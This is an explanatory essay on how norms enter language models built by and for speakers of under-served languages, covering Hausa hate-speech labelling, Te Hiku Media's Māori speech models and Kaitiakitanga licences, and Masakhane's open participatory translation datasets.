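# Whose norms get encoded when communities build their own language models

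## How a language model acquires norms, and who the community builders are

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. A few large companies make most of the widely used models, which work best in English. These companies serve speakers of some languages badly, including Hausa, Māori and Central Kurdish, so those speakers have started to build their own datasets and models. Knowingly or not, they also set norms, which are standards for what a model should and should not say. They sometimes write these norms down, but often the norms follow from the data, labels or licence they chose.

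The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled Twitter posts in 15 African languages, gives the word as an example of why the project's search for abusive Hausa keywords returned mostly harmless posts. If someone in Nigeria asks a chatbot whether it is rude to call a stranger *aboki*, a good answer is that it depends where they are. Whether a model gives that answer depends on a long series of decisions, and almost none of the people who make them have this word in mind.

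### From raw text to a released model

Developers start by collecting text. Most large models learn from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of over 300 billion web pages that a non-profit maintains. Developers filter it to remove duplicates and, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains, content they consider undesirable, such as hate forums and pornography. Whoever writes the filter decides what is undesirable, and a crude list of bad words that included *aboki* would remove friendly uses of the word along with hostile ones.

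Builders in small languages tend to have the opposite problem, with so little text that they have to argue about each source. They usually argue about the Bible, which churches translated into many languages that have little else in print. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) used New Testament text in 39 Indigenous languages for laboratory experiments, but treated it as potentially "toxic" data that no deployed system should use without the community's explicit agreement. Meta's speech technology team instead consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not think the New Testament too sacred for machine learning, according to *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023). In Papua New Guinea, speakers of Hula began collecting sentences because they wanted help with translating the Bible, according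 to *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026). Excluding the Bible can leave very little text. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez, 2025) had 3,440 sentence pairs for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil and its neighbours, all from short stories, teaching texts and a dictionary.

Next someone has to choose a spelling and a dialect. The AfriHate team took only Hausa in Latin script, although Hausa also has a tradition of writing in Arabic script. They also dropped posts that turned out to be in another language. That is a sensible rule for a Hausa dataset, but it probably removes *aboki* the insult, since southerners who use the word that way are mostly not writing in Hausa. (It may turn up in the project's Nigerian Pidgin or Yorùbá data instead.)

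Sometimes a norm is encoded without anyone consciously choosing it. Asadpour (2026), in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed a release of three synthetic voices for Central Kurdish. Kurdish writers still disagree about how to spell certain sounds, but the developers ran their text through a program that converts letters to sounds, which resolved every disputed case before training began. Asadpour adds that where several written standards coexist and no institution backs any of them, the variety that gets speech technology first tends to keep its lead, because later developers build on and test against what already exists. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for dialect data, recommends that dialect speakers help decide a dataset's scope, labels and release conditions. It also acknowledges that some dialects have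 no organised group to ask, so researchers must first find representative speakers.

Labelling is the first stage at which people judge the word directly. The AfriHate team gave its labellers annotation guidelines, written instructions on which label to give and why, and asked them to mark each post as hateful, abusive or neutral. Three native speakers labelled the Hausa posts, and a language lead, also a native speaker, checked quality. The final Hausa data has 343 hateful posts, 2,336 abusive and 3,965 neutral. The labellers' agreement score was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. With so few labellers, where they grew up matters a great deal, because three northerners could agree completely that *aboki* is neutral and get an excellent agreement score even if people from elsewhere would disagree.

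When labellers disagree, a project must also decide which label to keep. AfriHate generally took the majority label, but five of its languages had four labellers per post, which could produce ties. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that the "hate" label took priority in ties, so a post that half the labellers found neutral could enter the data as hate speech. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that communities write the guidelines and the criteria for an acceptable response before training begins. They might also decide that a system should not recognise or record certain speech, for reasons of privacy or cultural protocol.

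Most small builders start with a base model, an already trained model that often comes from a large company, rather than training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a chatbot, the examples are questions with good answers. Whoever writes the answer about *aboki* decides whether the model explains how the word's meaning differs by region or gives only the northern meaning.

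Those examples may come from elsewhere. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric AI*, looked at eight research groups working on languages other than English and found that they either translate existing datasets or create new ones. Translation carries over the situations in the original. New material also has to suit the speakers. AI4Bharat, a university laboratory in India, planned a role-play about hailing a cab for its speech recordings, but changed it to arranging transport for cattle or food grains after a pilot in a rural district. A cheaper method is to have a language model draft the data and speakers correct it, but any of the model's habits that the speakers miss stay in the data.

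In the next stage, preference training, developers show people two or more answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers as those people would, and then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes an "average" human preference and so treats disagreement as noise. If seven in ten raters are northerners who like the answer "it just means friend", that answer will tend to score highest. Whoever recruits the raters therefore has a lot of influence, probably more than they realise.

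Many developers also add a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or harmful. They can train one on data like AfriHate. If the labels mark *aboki* as abuse, the guard model may block the question before the chatbot can answer it. The norm comes from the labels and from how cautious the operator sets the guard model to be. Muhammad and colleagues write that many places in the Global South have already had both too little moderation and censorship based on keywords taken out of context.

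Finally, the licence determines who may correct a mistake. The licence for the Kurdish voices forbids commercial use and modified versions. The researchers were bound by the terms of the base model, which already barred commercial use, and by the writers and narrators of the audiobooks in the training data, who gave permission only on condition that nobody share altered versions. Asadpour found a fault in how the software reads long numbers, but nobody outside the project may publish the two-line repair. A stewardship licence, by contrast, lets a community decide who may use its language data or tools, and for what. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) names several such licences and frameworks, including Kaitiakitanga, Esethu and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. It traces the demand for them to projects that required a great deal of labour from speakers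 and gave them little money, credit or control in return.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means training models to serve people with different values, rather than assuming everyone shares the same ones. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it, and researchers still use their terms.

The first is Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of opinions a public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. For example, it would say that *aboki* is friendly in the north and can offend in the south. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

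A steerable model answers from a specified perspective when asked, such as that of a trader in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model can easily produce a stereotype of the trader rather than a realistic perspective.

Distributional pluralism is about proportions. If 60% of some population would call the word harmless, about 60% of the model's answers should too. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

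P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* for group *g*, and the right side is how often people in that group give it. One drawback is that a common but harmful opinion will come out often. Another is that developers have to say which population they mean.

The choice of population can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. People in one choose option A with probability 0.8, and people in the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the overall figure of 0.5 right but is off by 0.6 for each group. In the Nigerian case, such a model would label *aboki* an insult for most northerners and acceptable for most southerners, and it would still pass a national test. Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 specify both a form of pluralism and a human group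 to measure it against. None of the 29 checks whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, which is roughly the check needed for *aboki*.

### Why these languages are poorly served

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. English was the language of 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), but it is the first language of only about 5% of the world's people. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that Africa's over 2,000 languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Local effort does not remove the imbalance. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that Afrikaans and English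 make up about 84% of a corpus built for South Africa's eleven official written languages.

Azime and colleagues think this scarcity partly explains why models do worse in African languages. On seven kinds of task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now several generations old, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. They add that most safety research has also focused on English.

Colonial rule contributed to this scarcity. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that colonial languages became, and often remain, the languages of courts, schools and government, which left fewer occasions for formal writing in other languages. Colonial borders also divided communities, including Hausa speakers in what are now Nigeria and Niger.

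Researchers usually call such languages "low-resource", and some speakers object. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, prefers "under resourced" because he finds it insulting to describe a language community as low in resources while it still has living native speakers (*Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) objects on grammatical grounds, because "low-resource" suggests a permanent property of the language, whereas "low-resourced" describes a state that people can change. Smart and colleagues also note that critics see a colonial view in any talk of language as a resource to mine.

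Researchers also disagree on what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers and found four overlapping ideas behind the label: social and political conditions, people and devices, existing data and tools, and how much say the community has. Quechua is called low-resource even though it has millions of speakers. In one case from the review, a team recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, also known as Mohawk. Speakers told the team that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died, and this norm reduced the dataset to 3.46 hours.

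### Who holds authority among the builders

Some builders are organisations of the speakers themselves, such as Te Hiku Media and the Hula project. Hula has about 10,000 speakers. Members of a WhatsApp group started the project, 77 of them translated sentences, and the group's administrators became the reviewers. Members in the cities, who tend to have more spare money, pay into a prize pool for the village translators. The group has over 12,000 sentence pairs and plans to train a translation model next.

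In volunteer research networks, the best known of which is Masakhane in Africa, whoever does the work shares in the decisions. In a university laboratory the researchers decide, though they may try hard to include other people. AI4Bharat, for example, recruited speakers by age, gender, profession and education so that majority groups would not dominate, and paid them according to daily wages in their districts.

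Public programmes, such as Apertus in Switzerland, Latam-GPT in Latin America and BharatGen in India, answer to governments or public institutions. The Indian government launched BharatGen in 2024. BharatGen's first model had 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and about a quarter of its training data was in Indian languages, according to *Aligning AI with Culture* in Communications of the ACM.

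Companies that consult speakers still make the final decisions themselves. Cohere, a Canadian company, worked with the research group HausaNLP and used its data on the sentiment of African-language posts to build the multilingual model Aya. Other cases are harder to classify, such as Maritaca AI, which is a company but is also Brazilian and makes models for Brazilian Portuguese.

All of these builders can call their work "community" work, even though speakers' control over it varies widely. Olewale and colleagues suggest asking who started a project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs it from day to day, and who controls the data. They use the answers to define five levels. At the lowest level, outsiders consult speakers and do everything else themselves. At the highest, speakers start the project, run it and govern its data. They place their own Hula project at the highest level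 and six earlier projects lower, including two in which outsiders held authority in all four areas.

The description is common in research papers too. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) reviewed 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource language technology. Serving communities was a stated goal in 55% of them, while large technology companies clearly owned about 20% of the datasets and models. They argue that a speaker among a paper's authors may not represent the whole community's priorities, because people who share a language can differ in income, schooling, age and region.

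## The case for speakers owning and governing their language data

People who share a language can want different things, so someone has to decide which wishes a model will follow. Many Māori organisations think a community should act as guardian of its language data and settle the norms before anyone trains a model. The community would decide which recordings are suitable, which knowledge is private, and who may use and benefit from the result. By the time a company asks raters to compare a model's answers, it has already made most of those choices.

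### Guardianship

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, describes itself as the caretaker of the voices in its archive, not their owner. This reflects *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A *kaitiaki*, or guardian, has to look after recordings for other people, whereas an owner may sell them. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account of its own work, draws on the scholar Merata Kawharu, who derives a guardian's rights from ancestral ties. Those ties also bring duties to both ancestors and the living.

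Speakers' claim to own and govern their language data has some support in New Zealand's law and politics. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures. The law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and the national forum of tribal leaders considers data a taonga too. At an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig described information as a living treasure that people should steward rather than own, and warned against handing it to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

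The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes the principles of Māori data sovereignty, under which Māori decide which Māori data are open and which are restricted, and collective rights will sometimes prevail over those of individuals. New Zealand's Privacy Act, however, doesn't recognise collective privacy rights.

The CARE principles apply similar ideas to Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019. The letters stand for:

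- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

The Alliance meant CARE to complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A free download of Māori recordings could satisfy FAIR and still fail CARE if the speakers had no say in it. CARE is a set of principles rather than a contract, so a community that adopts it still has to work out who exercises authority over the data and what they will allow.

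### How Te Hiku built its speech model

Te Hiku has been broadcasting since 1990 and has archived much of what it recorded. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met at a *marae*, a communal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that began the station's move to digital. They also confirmed that its purpose was to nurture especially the Māori of the Far North. Staff later began transcribing interviews with elders by hand, but this was very slow. In 2018 they won public funding to train computers to do the transcription.

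Te Hiku needed many people to read sentences aloud, so it ran a competition through an app, according to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku promised the speakers that it would look after the audio as kaitiaki (guardians) and that they would still own it.

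The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone whose material went into Te Hiku's models gave full consent. This is easier to imagine for the competition than for the archive, since a person interviewed on the radio in the 1990s can't have had speech recognition in mind. Consent for the older recordings presumably came later, or from the community through meetings like the one in 2013. That would probably satisfy someone who accepts collective guardianship, but not someone who thinks only individuals can consent.

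*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes Te Hiku's next step, in which language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it enters a dataset. They can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that is not for everyone. They also choose whose speech the model should learn from. One project might use native speakers whom learners would want to imitate, and another might use a mix of ages, genders and tribes.

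The team measures progress by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of words the model replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Guardianship doesn't account for all of this improvement, because over the same period the team moved to a newer type of model and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

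Te Hiku refused to release a new model that had a lower error rate than the existing one and was less prone to losing text when a second person started speaking. Language specialists had read its transcripts and found errors in words spelled with *wh*. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *whakarongo* ("to listen") as *hakarongo*, but everyone spells it with *wh*. Earlier models had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

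In the formula above, that mistake counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra. In a transcript of 1,000 words it adds 0.2 percentage points, which improvements elsewhere can easily offset. The specialists also noticed that the model confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. They were willing to release a model with that fault, because either word gave a grammatical sentence, but not one that failed on the dialect of the five tribes it was for.

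The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every *h* sound as the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of the competition recordings, which contained a lot of regional speech, and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switched between languages. This fixed the fault, lowered the error rate further, and satisfied the specialists. In the blog post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, NVIDIA, whose software and chips Te Hiku used, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

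I expect a good company would catch the same fault if it employed fluent speakers from the Far North and let them stop a release.

Few seem to do so. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the pronunciation in Google's and OpenAI's tools was so bad that no proficient Māori speakers could have been involved. Guardianship adds a reason to wait, because Te Hiku answers to the people whose dialect the new model got wrong.

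### The terms of the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku publishes a separate version of its licence for each tool. In the preamble common to all versions, it argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so simply opening the data would expose them to a digital form of colonisation. It also calls the licence "a living license" that will change over time.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other programs use its speech tools. The first clause keeps guardianship of the interface with Te Hiku. According to Kukutai, the second bans surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. The Spinoff also lists discrimination among the banned uses. The license does not list permitted uses. Te Hiku may grant access to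 people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values, once they sign a legally binding agreement. Under the remaining clauses, people who submit data remain its guardians and may choose to let Te Hiku use it to improve the service.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers its transcription website. People who upload recordings remain their guardians and decide who in their organisation can see them, but nobody may use the site to build Māori datasets or language-processing models. Without that ban, a company could upload thousands of hours of Māori audio and train a rival model on the transcripts. The license makes no exception for other Māori, however, so a tribe that transcribed its own elders there would keep guardianship of the recordings but would apparently need Te Hiku's agreement before training a model on the transcripts.

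The version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, deals mostly with privacy. Recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. Users who share recordings make Te Hiku Media the guardian of those recordings and of the app's scores for them. Te Hiku may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, provided the purpose fits its values and the revival of the language.

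Te Hiku doesn't release its Māori data openly. It considers requests according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and says any benefit should go back to the source of the data. Other organisations need its approval to reuse the text of its licence. A New Zealand government lab has that approval and uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

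None of these clauses determines a model's output. A developer could obey all of them and still release the version that wrote *haka mua*. The clauses also don't cover how a chatbot should answer a question about a sacred story or a dispute between two tribes. The guardians shape a model's output by choosing the data and by refusing to release a model they dislike. Speech recognition also leaves them fewer moral choices than a chatbot would, because the right answer is usually whatever the person said. Te Hiku's record is therefore good evidence about consent and dialect, but weaker evidence about how guardians would handle contested answers.

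### A voice for three tribes

A newer project at the University of Waikato applies guardianship to a single dialect. Laurie Winkless described it in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026). Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech by Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, and trained an open-source model that can run offline. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell her real voice from the synthetic one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

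Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law. From a Māori perspective, it belongs to the collective, because she inherited it from her ancestors and has to protect it for her grandchildren. Keegan has therefore not released the model publicly, and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa.

Google donated the money with no conditions. Keegan was grateful but still thinks Māori should build their own tools, and says in the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) that "we can't rely on a large international company" to save the language. A local firm, Catalyst IT, donated a year of hosting and computing power. After that the guardians will need another way to pay for these, and a tribe that can't afford to run its model has less control over it than the word "guardianship" implies.

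Keegan wants each tribe to eventually have its own large language model. An undated University of Waikato report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, shows how hard that was a few years ago. The researchers wanted models they could run on campus, mostly on consumer graphics cards, so that no data had to go overseas. They couldn't afford to train one from scratch, so they took more than a dozen existing models and tried fine-tuning some of them on Māori text.

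Most of the results were poor. One translation model, trained only on English, could not produce the long vowels that Māori marks with a line, so *tāngata* ("people") came out as *tngata*. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 generated the false claim that the governments of India and Asia had agreed the Treaty of Waitangi. Another model translated questions into English instead of answering them. The researchers blamed the data. They had no good set of Māori questions and answers, so they had used Google Translate to translate part of an English set, and a native speaker found that such translations tended to be poor.

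They then stopped fine-tuning and gave unmodified models passages from a Māori document to consult. NeMo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA, gave reasonable answers, but most of the others produced repetitive text, nonsense, or replies that they didn't know. The report's summary gives NeMo's accuracy as 82%, but the section on NeMo contains only three sample answers and no scoring, so the figure deserves little weight. The newest models tested date from 2024, and open models have improved a great deal since. The lack of good Māori training examples is probably the more lasting finding, and guardians are well placed to solve that problem.

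### Can a licence bind firms that have already scraped the language?

A licence mostly can't stop companies from using a community's language data without permission. Winkless reports that ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori, learned from text and audio that companies took without permission. The Waikato researchers found that the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed Māori so well that they didn't bother to fine-tune it. A licence binds people who sign it or need something from the licensor, and these companies hadn't signed one and didn't need anything. Kukutai concedes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that weak intellectual property rights are a serious barrier. Kukutai thinks the best defence for now may be Māori communities themselves.

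Supporters of guardianship reply that there is still a lot to protect. The chatbots write the standard Māori of schools and national television, while Te Hiku's archive and Katipa's recordings hold dialects that the companies have much less of. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that Te Hiku has turned down technology companies that wanted to buy its data. Jones objected that earlier generations had suppressed the language and companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". Mahelona, also of Te Hiku, advises other communities not to store their recordings on YouTube or Facebook. The argument that there is still a lot to protect seems the strongest reply, though it works only for material that nobody has copied yet.

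Others want the law to change. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* argues that any national approach to AI should treat Māori data sovereignty as foundational. Not everyone describes the problem as theft. Taiuru (2025), in *AI and data governance*, writes that Māori is an official language and "can't be stolen or colonised", and also notes that generative AI has developed its own dialect of it. If Taiuru is right, the greater danger may be that learners pick up this dialect instead of the Māori their grandparents speak.

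### Who chooses the guardians?

Te Hiku represents its own region fairly well. Its trustees represent the five tribes, elders set its direction, and nine of the eleven people on its data science project are Indigenous. But 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North and probably can't easily take part in meetings there. The competition recordings came from all over New Zealand, so many contributors must belong to other tribes. They have entrusted their recordings to a guardian that answers to five tribes in the north.

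Other bodies have claims too. Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, worked with Google on how Google Maps pronounces place names, according to *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026). A trust that works for the national forum of tribal leaders has published its own AI safeguards, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*. Even "the tribe" is ambiguous. Keegan is talking to three tribes, but Waikato alone is a confederation of 33 tribes and sub-tribes, according to a brief from the research programme Tikanga in Technology.

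Supporters of guardianship would answer that nobody needs to choose a single guardian for all Māori, because ancestry already connects particular people to particular voices and custom governs how those people make decisions. Te Hiku's licences are consistent with this view, since each group that submits data remains its guardian. This is a reasonable answer to outsiders who ask for one national authority, but it helps less when a speaker disagrees with their own tribe's guardians. The licences provide no way to appeal, and such disagreements arise within every language group.

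### What speakers lose when tools stay closed

Te Hiku is a small team and acknowledges on its licence page, *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), that it can't respond to every request, although it puts Indigenous communities first, so a Māori student with a good idea may have to wait. Like the users of the Kurdish voices, outsiders also can't inspect closed data for mistakes or repair a model themselves. Te Hiku recognises a deeper problem in its 2022 account: communities afraid of exploitation sometimes withhold knowledge from their own people and so stop passing it on. That is a serious risk for a language that only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak fluently.

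Te Hiku is protective of its own data, but it built its first recogniser on open-source software from Mozilla and later used an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. The Waikato voice also depends on open tools. These projects would have been much harder if everyone had been as protective as Te Hiku.

Te Hiku replies that openness benefits people unequally. A company with thousands of processors can do far more with 310 hours of free Māori speech than a village school can, and could then charge the school for the result. Te Hiku also distinguishes closing data from closing access. Anyone can practise pronunciation with Rongo, and a separate app carries programmes from tribal radio stations across the country. Each station controls its own content. These arrangements work better for people who want to use the language than for those who want to build something new with it. Volunteer networks, which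 mostly favour open licences, worry more about the second group.

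## The case for open datasets built by volunteer speakers

Masakhane, the volunteer network of African language researchers, mostly publishes its datasets and models for anyone to use. The argument for this approach is that a model encodes the right norms when speakers take part in every stage, from choosing texts to checking the output, and everyone can inspect and change the result. According to *AfricaNLP BoF*, a set of slides from March 2026, the people who speak a language "must drive how their data is collected, labeled, and validated". Te Hiku relies on its specialists to stop a bad model, but an open project usually has nobody with that power. It therefore needs many speakers to notice faults, and it lets anyone who disagrees publish a different version.

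### How the 2020 translation project worked

Masakhane began with machine translation. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) described its first results. The paper's first listed author is ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", representing the whole community.

The paper starts with the jobs involved in machine translation. Content creators write texts, translators translate them, and curators choose which texts go into a dataset. Language technologists then train a model, and evaluators judge its translations. Plenty of people who know English and French can do each job. For most African languages, the curators and evaluators were often outsiders. A curator who can't read Igbo can't tell whether a sentence matches its translation, and an evaluator who can't read it has to trust an automatic score. Few African researchers were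 in a position to help. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences were African institutions.

Nekoto and colleagues proposed participatory research, in which people without research training help run a study. Their involvement ranges from only supplying data, as in crowdsourcing, to also helping define the problem and interpret the results.

Masakhane aimed for the higher levels. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles. Someone might join because they wanted school materials in their own language, follow a tutorial to train a translation model on Google's Colab service, and then tell the writers and translators what kinds of text the model lacked. Researchers abroad taught members about modelling and learned about the languages in return. The group met online, shared its notes and voted on its agendas. Within a year it had over 400 participants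 from at least 20 countries, and more than ten of them had published their own work at conference workshops.

Members produced 45 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with a standard test and a score. They covered translation from English into 32 African languages, from French into two more, and from English into three other languages. Each contributor picked the languages they cared about.

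Some members also created new text. A Nigerian team translated its own writings, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yorùbá and Igbo because it wanted models to learn from text that represented its culture. In Namibia, a participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

### What speakers found when they checked the translations

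Eleven members volunteered to check translations in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. They checked 707 in ten days. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications, so the team tested them on a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks instead.

The evaluators corrected each translation instead of giving it a mark. The team then measured how much they had changed:

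HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected translation

A score of 0 means the evaluator changed nothing. On the COVID-19 survey, the Yorùbá model scored 0.09 and the Igbo model 0.85, although they had trained on about the same amount of text.

The team also used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation.

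| Language | Training sentences | BLEU on JW300 | BLEU on COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Hausa (two evaluators) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |

In the survey, the reference for each of the model's translations was the evaluator's correction of it. This should have raised the scores, because the evaluator started from the model's words, but the Pidgin and Dendi scores still fell almost to zero. A developer who couldn't read those languages would have had only the JW300 scores to judge the model by.

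Igbo has many dialects, and the training text mixed them, so the one volunteer evaluating Igbo had to decide which dialect counted as correct. The high Yorùbá score could partly reflect a lenient evaluator. Only Hausa had two evaluators, and their judgements agreed modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect.

### What the Masakhane Playbook tells builders

In 2026 Masakhane began publishing the *Masakhane Playbook*, a guide to making datasets. Its advice on choosing texts is more about record-keeping than content. The playbook advises builders to record where each text came from, who contributed it and every later change, and to make sure that no group dominates. It leaves them to decide how to handle offensive or sensitive material according to the project's goals.

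The Playbook recommends that annotation guidelines define each label in simple terms, give examples that fit and examples that don't, and explain how to treat uncertain cases. Annotators should practise on the same items and compare their answers, repeating this until they reach "acceptable agreement". The Playbook also recommends recruiting people of different ages, genders, dialects and backgrounds. If the annotators consent, builders can record these details and check whether some groups label differently from others.

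The Playbook tells builders to respect a community's norms and also to "reinforce neutrality and objectivity in labeling". These instructions can conflict. An annotator relies on local norms to judge whether *aboki* is friendly or insulting, and there is no neutral answer.

To measure agreement between two annotators, the Playbook suggests Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

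Here *p_o* is the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of posts and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.7. The Playbook describes anything above 0.6 as "substantial". It lists unclear guidelines, an ambiguous task, and annotators who need more training as possible reasons for a low score, but omits the possibility that the annotators understood the task and have different norms.

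When annotators disagree, the glossary recommends adjudication, "typically by a senior annotator or a designated adjudicator", to produce one final label. This is common practice, but it fits poorly with the case for wide participation, because one person decides the cases where speakers' norms differ. The advice for workshops seems better. It tells facilitators to record where participants interpret the guidelines differently and send in those cases as feedback.

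The Playbook calls for documented consent that covers how a project will use the data, how long it will keep them, and the contributor's right to withdraw. It warns against relying on machine translation for consent forms, and distinguishes consent from a licence. A speaker might agree to be recorded without agreeing that anyone may sell a product made from the recording.

In early May 2026, the pages on resolving disagreements, the consent form and choosing a licence had headings but no text. Masakhane planned a first full release for the third quarter and invited proposals for chapters on subjects including consent, data sovereignty and fair pay.

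### Religious texts and the terms that come with them

Most of the text that Masakhane's 2020 models learned from came from JW300, which the volunteers used because it was available. Agić and Vulić's *JW300* describes the dataset as 109 million sentences in over 300 languages, mainly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!* on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), it was the second largest source of text for African languages after the Bible and covered more than 100 of them.

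Religious text isn't necessarily a bad source. The Nigerian and Damara volunteers also included religious stories and prayers, but they chose these themselves. With JW300, a religious organisation decided what to publish in each language, and its translators presumably chose the spelling, the dialect and the words for unfamiliar ideas. A translation model probably picks up mostly vocabulary and style from such text, but a chatbot could also pick up opinions. In their poster, Agić and Vulić asked what people should not learn from the dataset. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), which used JW300 to build a language model for a Ghanaian language, acknowledged the religious source but pointed to the articles' range of topics.

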